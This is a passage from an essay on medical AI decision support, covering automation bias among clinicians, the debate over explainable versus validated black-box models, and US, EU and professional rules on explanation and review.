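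By the third week, she writes "irregular margin, scar, growth" on nearly every form. The phrase is often true, but it now does little to distinguish one nodule from another. Suppose 90% of the nodules the software marks are cancer, and she writes the phrase for 90% of those and 80% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the phrase multiplies the odds of cancer by 90/80, from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so a surgeon who reads it can be 91% sure of cancer instead of 90%.

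The radiologist has good reason to save time. If the software marks 80 nodules a day and each form takes 45 seconds, the forms take an hour. The hospital could ask about a random tenth of her agreements, which would take six minutes. It should ask only after she has committed to an answer, so that she can't limit her careful checking to the cases with a form. The same form should appear when she disagrees, because otherwise disagreeing would become the quicker choice.

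Even a specific, accurate reason may be a rationalisation. The radiologist sees the software's box and label, accepts them, and then looks for a reason to write down. She finds that the margin is irregular, as it often is, and enters that. Anyone reading the form would think she had checked the finding, when in fact she had deferred to the software. She wrote this because the form gave her no way to say that she had deferred. A fourth option, "I relied on the software's record for nodules of this kind", would let her say so, and a colleague who read it would know that nobody had yet compared the scans. Radiologists would soon stop choosing this option if managers punished them for it.

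The hospital could prevent some of this by showing the radiologist the form before the software's mark. But she can't explain a nodule she hasn't noticed, and the software is most useful for those nodules. She could only give reasons for them after seeing the mark, and the record should show that she gave them then.

Then the software company adds a language model that drafts the reasons. For each marked nodule, the form now opens with three fluent sentences about its size, margin and growth, and the radiologist takes three seconds to click "sign". The software now supplies both the answer and the argument for agreeing with it, under her name. Because the drafts are specific to the patient and mention alternatives, an auditor who graded the text would report that reasoning in the department had improved, even though the forms no longer recorded the radiologists' own reasoning.

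The hospital could test for this by putting errors into some of the drafts, such as saying a nodule has grown when both scans show the same size, and counting how many she corrects before a colleague intercepts the report. It could also turn off drafting for this form, although she could still paste in text from a chatbot. Asking her in person would be harder to get around. At a weekly meeting, a colleague could show her three of her recent scans with the software's marks hidden, ask what she sees and why it matters, and then ask what she would have said if last year's nodule had been the same size.

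## The argument for requiring machines to explain themselves

A hospital that struggles to get reasons from its radiologists could ask the software company for them instead. An explanation requirement is a rule that a system must explain its output to its user or the patient. Defenders usually argue that patients need explanations because they have to consent to treatment, or that clinicians need them because they are responsible for it. Both arguments could hold even if explanations didn't improve accuracy. A newer argument, based on clinicians' skill, is harder to reconcile with the experiments described earlier, in which explanations did little to help clinicians tell right advice from wrong.

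Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides of the debate over when clinicians may rely on "black boxes", models so complex that nobody can follow how they get from a patient's data to an answer. On the Explanation View, a clinician may rely on a black box's output only if someone explains to her why the model produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough for the system to pass the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and medical devices pass.

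### What the patient needs to know

Holm takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who think doctors have a duty to follow a more accurate system but worry about what this does to patients. A black box ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It puts removing both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. She asks why this should work better than the alternatives, and her doctor doesn't know.

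The argument from the patient has three premises:

1. A patient can share in a serious decision, and properly consent to it, only if she knows why her doctor recommends one treatment over the others.
2. If the recommendation comes from a black box, the doctor cannot tell her why.
3. If the system explained its output, the doctor could.

The best-known objection is that the first premise would rule out much of ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Patients consent to both. Holm finds this objection in the philosopher Alex John London (2019) and in Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who argue that such drugs are acceptable because they have been tested in good trials.

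London also warns against trusting medical explanations too much, and the history of breast surgery supports him. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed the whole breast and the chest muscle beneath it because they believed taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. They could give every patient a clear reason for the operation, but trials later found that women survived just as long after less drastic surgery.

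Defenders of the first premise reply that "why?" can mean several things. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain what it does in the brain, but she can say who took part in the trials, how many of them improved, and how this patient resembles them. With a black box, she may not know which facts about the patient affected the ranking.

This reply preserves the premise but weakens the case for explaining outputs. If the patient mainly wants to know how women like her fared after each treatment, the doctor can answer from good follow-up data without knowing how the model works. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide much of the explainability that patients and physicians need to make their own decisions. The reply works less well when the model's advice depends on a combination of facts so unusual that there is no comparable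 group of patients. The doctor can then cite only the model's overall accuracy, and the patient is entitled to ask what about her led to the recommendation.

The third premise has problems of its own. Suppose the system explains that the tumour's grade, the woman's age and an old prescription counted most. She now knows something about the software but perhaps no more about her choice. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. (This is Søren Holm, whereas the author of the two views is Sune Holm.)

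Sune Holm gives the example of a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something she loves. The decision depends on her values as well as on the prediction, so Holm concludes that no output can settle it, however accurate the system is. That seems right, but it is mainly a reason for doctors to talk to Hannah, which they can do with or without an explanation from the machine.

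Holm limits the claim to decisions that doctor and patient should make together, and accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system only because it has proved reliable. The argument is therefore strongest for choices between treatments and weak for tasks such as checking an ECG for atrial fibrillation, which patients don't normally take part in.

### Answering for the decision

Suppose a doctor follows a model's advice to withhold an anticoagulant, the patient has a stroke, and she has to explain the decision at an inquiry. According to the argument from responsibility, she must account for the decision because she signed for it, and she can't do so if she doesn't know why the model advised as it did. Holm adds that clinicians have to fit a model's output into a fuller picture of the patient and justify the result. Hospitals that give clinicians this responsibility should also give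 them the means to carry it out.

In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues question this argument's starting point. They say the clinician usually does little more than a "sense check" on the machine but remains legally accountable for the decision, and so absorbs liability for recommendations she could neither understand nor control. They also mention the "second victim" experience, the distress clinicians suffer after a patient is harmed.

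A defender of explanations could answer that this is why the machine should explain itself, since the clinician would then understand what she was signing. But an explanation gives her control only if she has time to examine it and is free to reject the advice. Otherwise it could make her position worse, because a lawyer could point out that she accepted the reasons on her screen, even if she had only twenty seconds for the case. The alternative is to move some of the liability to the developer and the hospital, who choose the model and decide how much time she gets.

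A doctor probably also does not need the model's reasons to account for her decision. When she treats high potassium, she relies on a laboratory result, and nobody expects her to explain the analyser's electronics. She can say that the laboratory checks its machines and that the result fitted the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

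The doctor at the inquiry could likewise justify her deference by saying that the model had done well on patients like this one, and that she had looked for signs that this case was an exception and found none. To say this, she needs the model's test results and a statement of where it is unreliable.

The investigators may need more from an explanation than the doctor does, because to stop the same mistake from happening again, they have to find out what actually led the model to its advice. A plausible but false explanation would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that before we can blame or praise people, we usually need to know what really moved them, and that explanations produced after the fact often cannot give us this knowledge about an algorithm. The doctor's own blameworthiness, by contrast,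 depends on what she knew and how carefully she acted.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives a practical reason for the same caution, using case studies to argue that researchers' explanation techniques can be too complex, uncertain or restricted for the conditions under which policymakers and the law operate.

### Learning from the machine's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, ask what explanations could do for doctors, leaving aside what doctors owe to patients. They want practitioners to treat a model somewhat as they would a colleague, by examining its reasons, comparing them with their own and deciding whether to change their minds. Practitioners who do this should gain knowledge and keep their skills, and their patients should do better as a result.

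They define a system as transparent if a medical practitioner can realistically find out what she needs to know, for her purposes, about how it works. A model that is readable by design can meet this standard. So can a black box paired with a second model that explains it, but only if the second model closely matches how the first one works. They use three cases to make the argument.

A doctor decides on treatment X, then consults a transparent model that recommends Y. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into why, and learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a certain disease. She had not considered this, and she changes her mind. If she had deferred to a black box, this patient would have received the same treatment, but she would not have learned about the genetic disposition, which could help her treat later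 patients.

The case supports the claim that doctors can learn from a machine's reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons have to be the ones the model actually used. The doctor confirmed the genetic link by checking it against medical knowledge. If a chatbot had mentioned the link as one possible reason for Y, she could have checked it the same way and learned just as much, even if the model hadn't used ethnicity.

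Faithfulness matters more when the clinician thinks the model is wrong. Suppose the explanation cites the patient's ethnicity, which the record lists incorrectly. If the explanation is faithful, the advice rests on a false entry and she can disregard it. If it is unfaithful, the advice may have come from the patient's blood tests, and she could reject good advice because of an error that had no effect on it.

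A doctor favours X, but a black-box model that has proved more accurate than human practitioners recommends Y. If she keeps to X, she knowingly chooses what will probably be worse for the patient. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think switching may compromise her integrity, and they cite Bernard Williams, who argued that requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from their own actions. They consider it worse if she invents a reason for Y, because she could deceive both herself and her patient.

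"Integrity" may be too strong a word here. In Williams's best-known example, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons is offered a job developing them. A doctor's belief that X would work slightly better than Y is not a conviction of that kind, and most doctors would drop it at once if a good trial favoured Y. A family doctor who follows a heart specialist's advice hasn't betrayed herself either, because she is acting on her own judgement that the specialist is more likely to be right.

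The dilemma also remains when the model is transparent. The doctor may read its reasons, find nothing wrong with them and still think X is better. In the earlier example of a radiologist and more accurate software, the software was right in 69% of their disagreements. Reading its reasons helps only if it lets her identify some of the 31% in which the software was wrong. Otherwise she faces the same choice as before, though she can now describe the disagreement to a colleague.

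A patient arrives at a general practice with difficulty breathing. The nurse suspects cardiac arrest rather than, say, asthma, but can't say why. An AI model gives the same diagnosis and points to the pattern of breathing. The nurse now has a reason to give to others and a sign to look for in future patients.

The cardiac arrest example is medically odd, since someone in cardiac arrest has collapsed and needs chest compressions immediately. A better example is a doctor who senses from the doorway that a feverish baby is seriously ill. Suppose a model also flags the baby, with mottled skin as the reason. The doctor looks, sees the mottling and can now point a colleague to a sign they can check.

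She can now justify her hunch, but she may not know what caused it. She may have reacted to the baby's cry. Nisbett and Wilson found that people readily accept a plausible cause as the real one, so she might come to believe that the skin had alerted her. This does no harm to the first baby, but it could harm a later one if she started to dismiss her hunches whenever the skin looked normal.

### From transparency to skill

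In all three cases, the clinician forms a view before she learns the model's. Lim and colleagues say little about this, but forming a view first may help her skill as much as transparency does. A doctor who opened the transparent model first would read about the genetic risk without discovering that she had overlooked it. The argument is therefore strongest when the system also has clinicians commit to a view before they see the model's.

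The argument also assumes that clinicians will examine a machine's reasons when given them. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on automated systems, although the effect depended on the kind of explanation and the field. The medical experiments described earlier are less encouraging, since some clinicians seemed only to skim the reasons.

Reading a machine's explanations, even carefully, may not preserve a doctor's ability to reason through a case herself. The students who improved by explaining cases to themselves had to produce the explanations. A doctor who reads a good argument every day practises judging arguments. She will need that skill to catch the machine's errors, but she may still become worse at starting from a breathless patient and working out what to look for.

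The evidence that people learn from transparent models comes mostly from research. Lim and colleagues describe a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients on a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. The model linked outcomes to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and researchers then developed a new score that included it. In another example, models could detect a patient's race from X-rays when trained professionals could not. This is a strange example to use in favour of transparency, because researchers discovered the ability by testing the models' outputs, and ruled out several obvious cues without finding what the models were using.

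Lim and colleagues offer a reason to prefer transparent models, but a hospital has to weigh that reason against other considerations, such as accuracy. They do not argue that transparency is necessary, or even that it is best on balance, so their argument is not strong enough to justify a legal ban on black-box models.

### Doubts about explanations added afterwards

Some methods explain a black-box model by changing a patient's details slightly, seeing how the output changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model for similar patients, and its weights, such as those for age and blood pressure, serve as the explanation.

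Two methods of explaining a model's output can contradict each other even when the model is a one-line rule. Suppose a model flags anyone who is over 70 or has poor kidney function, and a patient meets both conditions. One method changes one factor at a time. The flag stays whether it changes her age or her kidney function, so it gives neither factor any weight. Another method changes both together and gives them equal weight.

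Babic and Cohen base their case on such weaknesses. They say the explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced after the fact. An explanation that is only one of several cannot safely guide action. If the patient in the example improved her kidney function because the second method had identified it as the cause, the model would still flag her for her age. Babic and Cohen call the algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they supply reasons that may have had no part in the decision.

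Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion about medicine. According to Holm, they think such explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, but that clinicians should not use them to justify individual outputs. The three want developers to test each system thoroughly on many different populations, and to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

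Holm replies that an explanation can be simplified and still be genuine. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that exert no force on one another, but it still explains why a sealed can may burst when heated. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make clinicians more accurate when they use it, and help them justify their decisions.

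The comparison with the gas law holds only to the extent that the machine's explanation has been tested. Engineers know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and by how much, but a doctor looking at a heat map has no similar guide to its errors. Holm accepts that developers have not yet produced explanations that meet the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it is too early to assume that they never will.

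Lim and colleagues avoid much of this criticism by restricting their argument to explanations that closely match the black box, but the argument may then apply to very little. They acknowledge that there may be no accurate enough explanation of a worthwhile black box, or that an accurate one may be too complicated for anyone to understand, and they remain neutral on both points. Also, if a simple model gave the same answers as the black box for the same reasons in nearly every case, a hospital could use the simple model instead.

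Babic and Cohen recommend something close to that. They favour models that people can read directly, where these suit the task, such as a linear regression, which adds up weighted factors, or a decision tree with few branches. They concede that such models will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine, but would rather acknowledge that loss than pretend that explanations can avoid it.

### Explanations or justifications?

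Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), whose argument Lim and colleagues discuss at length, doubt that people should want the real reasons for a model's output. In their example, a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and the explanation shows that it gave heavy weight to his liking for badminton. Even if the explanation is accurate, Hal can't use it to reason about the recommendation, because he can't tell whether badminton stands in for something medically important or reflects a bias in the training data.

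Explaining an output is different from justifying it, as with MYCIN. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore imagine a "justifiable AI", a language model that takes another system's recommendation and produces one or more plausible reasons for it. The reasons need not be the ones that led to the recommendation. In Hal's case, they might be that chemotherapy would probably not extend his life by much and that he has said he wants to stay at home. Hal and his doctor could discuss both.

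Lim and colleagues agree that justifications can sometimes help people think critically, but their main objection is that a skilled advocate can justify anything. If a doctor hired a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions, her patients would learn nothing from a good argument for an operation, because they would have heard an equally good one for any other. The same problem arises when a language model has to defend every recommendation. In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V wrote rationales for right and wrong labels alike, which shows that this is a real risk.

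The objection applies only if the advocate must defend whatever recommendation it receives. A system could instead argue for each of the main options, or report when it finds no good case for the recommendation. Lim and colleagues accept that a justifier could be very valuable if it reasoned well and pointed out the first model's mistakes. But they argue that nobody would know whether its reasoning predicts anything. The first model's way of reaching answers has at least proved accurate on new patients. They also ask why the justifier shouldn't make the recommendations itself if its reasoning proved just as accurate.

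They also defend the badminton explanation. A doctor could guess that badminton stands for an active life, then ask Hal what he wants from the time he has left. The conversation might well be useful, but the doctor has to supply the connection herself, which is close to the gap-filling that Lim and colleagues warned against with the opaque recommendation. Her guess also fits the advice badly, since active patients usually tolerate chemotherapy better.

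Their practical proposal is open to their own objection as well. They want explanations in everyday language that clinicians with no training in computing can use, and suggest that a second language model could write them. That model might turn a meaningless list of weights into a convincing story. To prevent this, developers would have to test whether its explanations are faithful to the first model.

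A justification and a faithful explanation can't substitute for each other. Hal needs a justification, which his doctor can check against his scans and his wishes. Someone trying to find out whether the system has learned a bias needs a faithful explanation, and the mention of badminton, useless to Hal, would be an excellent clue. A rule that requires only "reasons" would let developers supply whichever kind is easier to produce, which will usually be the justification.

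### What a rule could demand

The word "explainable" covers several demands that legislators could make separately.

| Requirement | What supports it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model | Skill, and finding the cause after harm | May be less accurate |
| An explanation of each output | Shared treatment decisions, and skill if the explanation is faithful | May be persuasive but false |
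| Evidence of reliability | Consent, and accounting for deference | Doesn't show which answers are wrong |
| Disclosure of data and limits | Consent, and fairness to the clinician who signs | Helps only if someone reads it and applies it to the patient |

The argument from skill supports readable models most strongly, because the reasons such a model shows are the ones it uses to make its predictions. In a well-known example, models that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct for the hospitals in the data, where doctors sent such patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues could see the rule in a readable model and change it. London replies that users should have asked what they could learn from the data and used the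 model only for the task it had been tested on. That is good advice, but users are more likely to follow it after seeing that the model treats asthma as protective.

A readable model can be accurate. Lim and colleagues mention an emergency risk score called SERP that is readable and performs very well. When a readable model is less accurate, clinicians might make up for the difference. Suppose a hospital replaces a black box that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases with a readable model that is right in 880. Patients benefit only if clinicians who can see the model's reasons make up the 20 lost answers, by correcting more errors or overturning fewer right answers than they did with the black box. A trial could measure whether they do, but comparing the two models alone could not.

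Most people seem to take the requirement to mean an explanation of each output, which is the version with the weakest support. Such an explanation is useful to a patient choosing between treatments if it compares the options and the doctor can check it. It helps the clinician's skill only if it is faithful to how the machine produced the output, the condition current methods have most trouble meeting.

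The arguments from the patient and from responsibility support evidence and disclosure at least as strongly as they support requiring explanations. The woman with breast cancer needs to know how similar patients fared, and the doctor at the inquiry needs to know whether the model had worked for patients like hers. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, takes a similar position on automated decisions in general. She argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from such systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. But outcomes are averages, and a doctor with an unusual patient also needs to know which patients the developers left out of the data.

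Lim and colleagues accept that in emergencies the harm from delay may outweigh the benefit of weighing a model's reasons. In one study they cite, each extra minute before an ambulance reached a child in cardiac arrest cut the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. Even so, some emergency staff in another study wanted to know why a system had made a diagnosis, so that they could decide whether to investigate further.

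A single rule for all clinical software would therefore be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Legislators could require evidence of reliability and disclosure of limits for every system, since both help patients and clinicians whether or not anyone can interpret the model. For systems that recommend treatments from tables of patient data, they could also require developers to show that an interpretable model performs worse when clinicians use it before selling a black box.

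## What current law and professional rules require

A clinician who merely defers to decision support software could comply with nearly all the rules that mention explanations. Most of these rules bind the company that makes the software. Some give the patient a right to an account of the decision, and a few concern what the clinician has to review or write in the record. In most places, a radiologist breaks no rule if she accepts the software's mark on a nodule because the software is usually right, then signs the report.

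### The American test for exempt software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and makers often need its permission before they sell one. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

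1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from an ECG or a laboratory test.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

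Software that reads scans, colonoscopy video or ECGs fails the first condition, so the exemption matters mainly for drug alerts, risk scores and language models that work from text.

The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, not whether clinicians defer to it. A clinician who never opens the explanation breaks no law, and the software stays exempt. Since FDA does not review exempt software before sale, the law relies on the clinician's review to catch problems that the agency might otherwise have caught, but her ability to do so is not part of the test.

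In the version of the guidance issued on 29 January, FDA (2026) recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show the patient facts relevant to the recommendation and flag any missing data. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer drugs qualifies because the doctor gets the full study reports and can see which studies best match her patient. Similar software for depression fails because it provides neither. This information gives doctors reasons that concern the software as well as reasons that concern the patient. A doctor who read only the software's test results and then followed the ranking would be deferring, though with good grounds.

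### What changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated a risk score for a particular disease as too specific to meet the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the earlier guidance was criticized. FDA still holds that a single specific recommendation fails the condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

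FDA also changed how it treats software for urgent decisions. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language that automatically failed such software on the third condition, and now considers urgency mainly under the fourth. It does so because it expects automation bias to increase when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental.

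The guidance gives pairs of examples that differ in one respect.

| Software FDA would leave alone | Similar software it regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Possible diagnoses, from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | A definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
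| A suggested antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same, with a diagnosis of infection from spectroscopy data |
| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

A score for long-term cardiovascular risk can therefore reach doctors without FDA review, while an alarm for sepsis cannot. This makes sense if doctors use the extra time to check the score, but they may not. In Rahdari and colleagues' study, clinicians skimmed a language model's output even though they were not treating an emergency.

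A language model is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor pastes in the summary of the woman with three weeks of fever and a new heart murmur, and the model returns a ranked list of diagnoses. The list resembles FDA's example of possible diagnoses, and the software can meet the first three conditions if it does not analyse a scan or an ECG. The fourth is harder to meet because FDA wants recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the doctor can understand independently, and it regulates software that reaches a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. A model that links each suggestion to a current guideline has a better claim to the exemption than one that answers from its training alone.

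FDA would also like doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A model's written rationale appears to show this, but FDA's recommendations include no test of whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Device law depends on the use a maker intends, so a company that does not offer its general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis may avoid the device rules even though doctors use it for diagnosis every day.

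### Labels for software in health records

A separate federal rule covers decision support built into electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these records, and hospitals need certified ones to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", a kind of label sometimes called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, which uses are out of scope, and the data used to train and test it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to show them the source attributes.

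Less than two years later, ONC dropped the requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends it from 28 December, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the labels. ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

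TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged. Other critics accepted that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside, but said clinicians were not the main readers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) identifies the intended readers as the committees that choose a hospital's software and later check whether it performs as the supplier promised. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, but a small clinic may have little power to negotiate.

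The labels never prevented deference, because a clinician could ignore them and accept every answer. They did help hospitals justify deference by giving them a standard place to look for evidence that a tool had worked on similar patients. Abolishing the labels changes nothing for a clinician who accepts every answer, but a careful hospital now has to do more work to find out when its clinicians should trust the software.

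Nonalgorithmic argues that for tools FDA does not review, the only remaining federal minimum requirement is a nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That slightly overstates the gap, since makers that rely on the Cures Act exemption still have to let clinicians review the basis of the software's recommendations, though nobody checks this before the software goes on sale. ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

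### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, information that helps users explain the output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, override its output and "remain aware" of "automation bias".

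A clinician can be aware of automation bias and still defer to the system. She may have good reason to, if the instructions show that it outperforms her on patients like hers. Articles 13 and 14 enable her to question the system's output but do not require her to do so in any particular case.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the separate uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. A hospital that buys a detector in July 2028 could therefore keep using it for years without its maker having to meet Article 14.

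The duties may also be reduced before they apply. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it will limit some of the AI Act's requirements in those areas. A companion article in the same publication describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to lower the risk class of some medical software. Software that no longer needed an outside assessment as a result would probably avoid the high-risk duties too.

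### What a patient can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who is eligible for public healthcare. Software that diagnoses a lung nodule is normally high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because Annex III lists it, so Article 86 does not cover it.

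Under Article 86, a patient whom software placed at the back of the queue in an emergency department could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but a patient whom software wrongly cleared of cancer could not. The hospital could answer the first patient by describing what the software contributed and the main grounds for the decision. If the nurse simply followed the software, saying so might satisfy much of the requirement. Article 86 also depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027.

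The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, generally restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A doctor's signature seems to take most medical decisions outside these rules, but a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes this less certain. The German company SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

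By analogy, if a doctor nearly always follows a risk score, the score itself could count as the decision, even though she signs for the result. The patient would then have rights that he would not have had if she had checked the score properly. The court has so far applied this reasoning to credit, and a judge might well treat a doctor differently from a bank, because a doctor usually examines the patient and can depart from the score.

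In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a copy of the algorithm would not, since few people could understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

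The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, which is more than FDA asks for. A plausible rationale that a second model wrote afterwards would not be enough. The court's suggestion about different data resembles the changed-case test for clinicians described earlier.

France's bioethics law of August 2021 has rules specifically for medicine. It requires a professional who uses a medical device that learned from large amounts of data to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. The device's designers must make sure that its workings can be explained to users, but they could arguably do so without explaining each output. A French doctor who defers to the device can comply by telling her patient that the hospital used AI on his scan and that the result showed signs of cancer, without saying why she agrees.

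### What clinicians owe the record

Texas regulates the clinician directly. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients they are using it. The statute does not require practitioners to reach their own conclusion first or to record why they agree. A doctor has reviewed the record if she reads an AI-written assessment, finds nothing obviously wrong and signs it, even if she could not have written it herself.

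The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. Following one without a rationale, it added, may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This advice comes closest to requiring doctors to have reasons for agreeing with a machine. A doctor who rubber-stamps recommendations would not satisfy it, but one who defers to the system because of its record might, since the advice leaves open whether "it did as well as specialists in a trial on patients like mine" counts as a rationale. Each state board can adopt or ignore the advice.

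Australia's regulator of health professionals, Ahpra, expects practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output and to understand a tool well enough to use it safely, for example by reading about how its developers tested it and when not to use it. A clinician who has read this material and decides to trust the tool within its limits has exercised judgement about the tool. The guidance may also require her to exercise judgement about the patient, depending on how a tribunal would read it.

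In its 2025 policy, the American Medical Association calls for clinical AI tools to come with safety and efficacy data and with explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. It says that an independent body, rather than the developer, should decide whether a tool is explainable, and that intellectual property claims should not outweigh the need for an explanation. The policy does not require physicians to use the explanations. Independent assessment would be an improvement if the assessors tested the explanations for faithfulness and measured whether clinicians rejected more wrong answers. If they only asked physicians whether the explanations were clear, they could approve the most persuasive ones.

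None of these bodies requires hospitals to record how often review changes the machine's answer. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84%. The AI may have passed doubtful requests to a person, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong, but it does show that the reviewers were not accepting whatever the AI had decided.

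### What jurors and physicians make of it

An injured patient who sues an American doctor has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard. Courts judge this from medical records, guidelines and expert testimony, according to *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Following a machine's advice is therefore neither negligent in itself nor an automatic defence. The few experiments on how jurors might judge a doctor who did so used written scenarios, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial.

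Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had about 2,000 American adults judge a physician whose patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

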